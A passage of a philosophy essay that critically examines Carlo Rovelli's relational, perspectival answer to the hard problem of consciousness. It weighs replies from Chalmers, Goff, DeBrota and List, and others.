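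Rovelli traces the dualist assumption to the medieval belief in a soul that outlives the body. People once found it hard to accept that the heavens are like the earth and that humans are related to other animals, and he thinks people are drawn to the hard problem for similar reasons. He doesn't deny that people have experiences, or even souls. Sunsets stayed real after astronomers learned that the earth turns, and he expects experience to stay real once we understand it as a natural phenomenon. So he isn't an illusionist and is closer to the identity theorists, but he relies less on evidence about brains than on an account of what scientific knowledge is.

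### Guessing what a finished science will leave out

Rovelli asks how anyone can know now what we would learn by understanding something we don't yet understand. He says consciousness, like thunderstorms, is hard to explain because it is very complicated. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues that science will never explain experience because it hasn't done so yet.

Chalmers thinks that however many functions neuroscientists explain, it will be a further question why experience goes with them. Neuroscience is unfinished, but people can sometimes tell what unfinished work will leave out from the kind of work it is. If surveyors set out to measure the heights of an unexplored island, nobody knows what their map will show, but it won't show how the fruit tastes.

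Rovelli could answer that scientists sometimes change what they include in their maps, as James Clerk Maxwell did when he added electromagnetic fields to Newton's physics. But DeBrota and List (2026) point out in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* that Chalmers uses this example himself. He wants scientists to add experience to the basic properties of the world, much as Maxwell added fields. If a future science closed the gap this way, that would show that Chalmers was right, not Rovelli.

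Rovelli's doubt is more convincing when applied to predictions about what people will find intelligible. Nagel's pre-Socratic philosopher couldn't have guessed how matter could be energy, and we may be equally bad at guessing which explanations of pain would satisfy our descendants.

### One event from two sides

Rovelli's main proposal is that first-person and third-person accounts are two perspectives on the same event. A process in a brain affects that brain in one way and an outside observer in another, and he says it would be strange if it appeared the same to both. This explains why a dentist who looks at a scan of a patient with toothache doesn't feel the ache. The dentist's brain isn't in the state that the patient's is in, so we don't need a non-physical ache to explain the difference.

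Rovelli's proposal draws on relational quantum mechanics, his interpretation of quantum theory, in which physical quantities have values only relative to other systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics*, any physical system can be the observer, and minds have no special role. So a camera has a perspective on a tomato, and so does the table under it.

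A camera even has something like an inner perspective. It can check its battery's charge through its own circuits, while an engineer checks the same charge with a voltmeter. The same event affects the camera and the engineer differently, yet presumably the camera doesn't feel its battery running down. Having two perspectives on an event therefore doesn't explain why either is felt. Rovelli calls subjectivity "just a special case of a perspective" but doesn't say what makes it special. In an earlier remark that Closer to Truth's *Rovelli’s Relational Physics* quotes, he granted that there is "nothing specifically psychic or mental" in how one system relates to another. He could say that brains are far more complex than cameras, or that they model themselves, but then the explanation would come from the complexity or the modelling, and we could ask why either is felt.

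*Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), a set of Rovelli's lectures, introduces perspective with a Chinese story. Zhuangzi watches some fish from a bridge and remarks that they are happy. Hui Shi objects that Zhuangzi isn't a fish, so he can't know. Rovelli's account explains why the river looks different from the bridge and from the water. But an underwater camera would also have a view from the water, and Hui Shi wouldn't ask whether the camera is happy, as he might about the fish.

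Another difficulty concerns the word "normal". Rovelli calls the difference between the two accounts of experience a "normal perspectival difference". Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30. The passenger's speed is 1 relative to the train, and relative to the platform it is

30 + 1 = 31 metres per second.

Nobody finds this mysterious, because a simple rule converts one perspective into the other. Love points out that the laws relating perspectives in relational physics are not stated from any perspective, and that no similar rule leads from a description of neurons to an experience. With such a rule, Mary could have worked out how red looks before she left her room. Rovelli can say that neuroscientists may find one, and they probably will for some features of colour, such as which shades look alike. But until they find one for how red looks, the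 difference isn't a normal difference of perspective.

DeBrota and List give Rovelli some support. They observe that almost everyone in the debate, from strict physicalists to Chalmers, tries to describe a single objective world as a well-informed outsider would see it. They think consciousness may give us reason to abandon that picture, and one alternative they consider is relationalist. But their own example suggests that relative facts may not be enough. List, looking at his computer, can think "I am seeing a beige screen", which isn't a fact from the standpoint of someone looking elsewhere. "Christian List is seeing a beige screen at this moment" is a fact for everybody. "The screen appears beige relative to List" seems to be one too, so the relative fact doesn't capture what was special about the first thought.

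To capture it, Rovelli might have to accept facts that hold only from one subject's standpoint, which DeBrota and List describe as a very unorthodox idea. If he treats "I" as another way of expressing the ordinary fact, he returns to the type-B materialist position, which places the difference in our concepts.

### Goff's reply to an earlier proposal

Philosophers had discussed Rovelli's views before the *Noema* essay appeared. In *Relations and Panpsychism*, Rovelli (2021) suggested that relational physics supports one panpsychist idea, that something like the perspective of a conscious being exists throughout nature, but removes much of the motivation for genuine panpsychism. The panpsychist philosopher Philip Goff replied to this article in *Putting Consciousness First*, a collection of replies to critics.

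Goff thinks the proposal depends on an ambiguity in the word "perspective." When we say that a person has a perspective, we often mean that there is something it is like to be that person, but a physicist who says that an electron has one means only that the theory describes systems in relation to one another. An electron can have a perspective in this sense without experiencing anything.

He then separates two gaps. The first is between physical processes and the fact that anybody experiences anything, and the second is between the quantities in physics and the qualities of experience, such as the smell of coffee. He says that even if relational physics closed the first gap, the second would remain, because a physical theory can locate red among the other colours but can't express its redness, and so can't explain it.

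The point about ambiguity applies equally to the 2026 essay, where "perspective" covers both what a brain undergoes and what an observer sees from outside. Goff's argument about qualities is less decisive, because he has to assume that a description of redness must make clear what redness is like, which is the point in dispute. Rovelli holds that an outside observer might describe the same events "using other names", and a theory could describe redness under another name without anyone recognising it from the description. Type-B materialists say something similar.

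In the 2021 article, Rovelli also raised a version of his doubt about prediction, arguing that what we can conceive depends on our concepts, which change and are sometimes wrong. Goff agrees except about consciousness, because he thinks we know that we have experiences with more certainty than we know any scientific fact. That seems a good reason to think there is something to explain, but a weaker reason to think our concept of consciousness will never need revising, since someone can be certain of having a headache and wrong about what a headache is.

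Goff sees no "stable middle ground between Dennett and Chalmers". He still held the core of this view in an online exchange in February 2026, which Veit reprinted that December in *My Debate With Philip Goff* (2026). Type-B materialism looks like a counterexample, since its defenders agree with Chalmers that there is more to explain than behaviour but also agree with Dennett that consciousness is physical. Whether their position is stable depends on whether the identity between conscious and physical states can go unexplained.

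### Why does a cat look like a cat?

Rovelli thinks the look of red needs no explanation, because "red", as the name of an experience, refers to the process we undergo when we see, remember or think about the colour. He says asking why the colour looks red is like asking why the animal we call a cat looks like a cat.

"Why does a cat look like a cat?" is a trivial question if it asks only why a thing we call a cat looks like the things we call cats. But it could also ask why the animal has whiskers and slit pupils, which biologists can answer by explaining how cats hunt and how kittens develop. "Why does red look red?" also has a trivial reading, and Rovelli is right to dismiss it. But people who raise the hard problem can ask their question without using the word "red". They want to know why this process looks like anything, and why it doesn't look the way the process we call "green" does,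 and giving the process a name doesn't explain either.

Rovelli's use of "red" also covers too much. Someone can think about red paint while looking at a lawn, without anything looking red to them, so the word names some processes in which something looks red and others in which nothing may. His account of "experience" has the same problem on a larger scale. He says the word denotes events that happen inside us and make us what we are, which would include the release of growth hormone.

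Rovelli suggests that we arrive at the mental by "subtraction from a complete physical account". A mental description keeps the salient features of a physical process and omits the rest, as we can talk about a kitchen table without mentioning its atoms. This works for the table because anyone with the full account could see how its shape and solidity follow from the atoms. But if we leave the synapses out of a full account of a brain seeing red, we get a rougher account of the same brain, which can't include the look of red unless the full account already did. Rovelli would say that it did, because the process is the experience. Subtraction then explains how we talk about experience, but the answer to the hard question has to come from the claim that the process and the experience are identical.

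### Harmless and harmful circles

People do science with their brains, and brains are among the things science describes. Rovelli sees nothing wrong with this circle and doesn't think it needs a starting point. In *Carlo Rovelli takes aim at analytic philosophy's naive realism*, an interview with Ozbir Kip, he credits the Buddhist philosopher Nagarjuna with the insight that "What is the ground of everything?" is a bad question, whether the answer is matter, consciousness, God or language.

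Rovelli is right that circularity in knowledge can be harmless, because a method can correct itself even when it relies on what it studies. An anatomist needs working eyes to study how eyes work, but can still discover that each eye has a blind spot that went unnoticed in everyday seeing.

A circular definition can't explain experience. Someone who learns that a bank is where bankers work, and that bankers are people who work in banks, has learned nothing about money. Rovelli writes that the world he has access to is the information he has about it. If "information" means whatever he is aware of, the term already assumes experience and can't explain it. In the Princeton seminars, he gives the word a more modest meaning. If two balls are chained together so that both must be in the same box, finding one tells us where the other is, so one ball carries information about the other. That definition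 isn't circular, but it applies to balls that feel nothing. Rovelli doesn't claim to define experience in either way, so he escapes the charge of circularity, but that doesn't explain why anything is felt.

He adds that there is a "hinge" between any representation and the thing that embodies it, which is a special point but not a gap. A map lying on the ground it depicts might be an example. Chalmers and Jackson allow for something like this when they add a "you are here" marker to the physical facts. The remaining question is whether the truths about experience follow from those facts and the marker together.

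### Does the question assume two things?

According to Rovelli, dualism enters when people imagine science as a description of the world from outside. This leaves the knower out of the world described, so they have to add the knower back as a second kind of thing. Tom Clark objected similarly to asking how experience "arises from" brain processes, and his objection applies equally to "accompanies". If pain is a brain process, it can't arise from that process or accompany it, just as the burglar in Smart's example can't be correlated with himself.

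Chalmers's rewording, which asks why certain physical systems are conscious, avoids this. He doesn't always stick to it. In his reply to Clark and the other commentators, he also asks why performing a function is "associated with" experience. The slip does no harm, because someone who is sure that every pain is a brain process can still ask why some brain processes feel like something to the person when those that control blood sugar don't.

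Positing a soul would not remove the problem either. DeBrota and List quote Nagel's remark that it is just as hard to see how a mental substance could have subjective properties as how a physical one could. If the problem arises for souls as well as brains, belief in souls can't be its source. In the survey of philosophers, about twice as many accepted the hard problem as rejected physicalism, which also suggests that the problem doesn't come from belief in souls.

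Rovelli's diagnosis does fit some of his critics. In Mind Matters' *Can We Talk the Hard Problem of Consciousness Out of Existence?*, a direct reply to the essay, the journalist Denyse O'Leary, who has co-written a book defending the immortal soul, argues that our perspectives can't be material because nobody can weigh or measure them. The argument is poor, since nobody can weigh the view from a hill, and that doesn't make the view immaterial.

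Rovelli concludes that there is neither a metaphysical gap nor an explanatory one, and he treats the two as a single mistake, although Levine had separated them. His case against the metaphysical gap is reasonable. Two very different descriptions can apply to one event, and the difference between them doesn't show that the event has a non-physical part. This should persuade anyone who infers dualism directly from the contrast between a headache and a brain scan. But a person can agree that there is only one event and still not understand why it hurts. To close this explanatory gap, Rovelli would need to identify what a brain in pain has that a camera checking its battery lacks, and explain why having it hurts.
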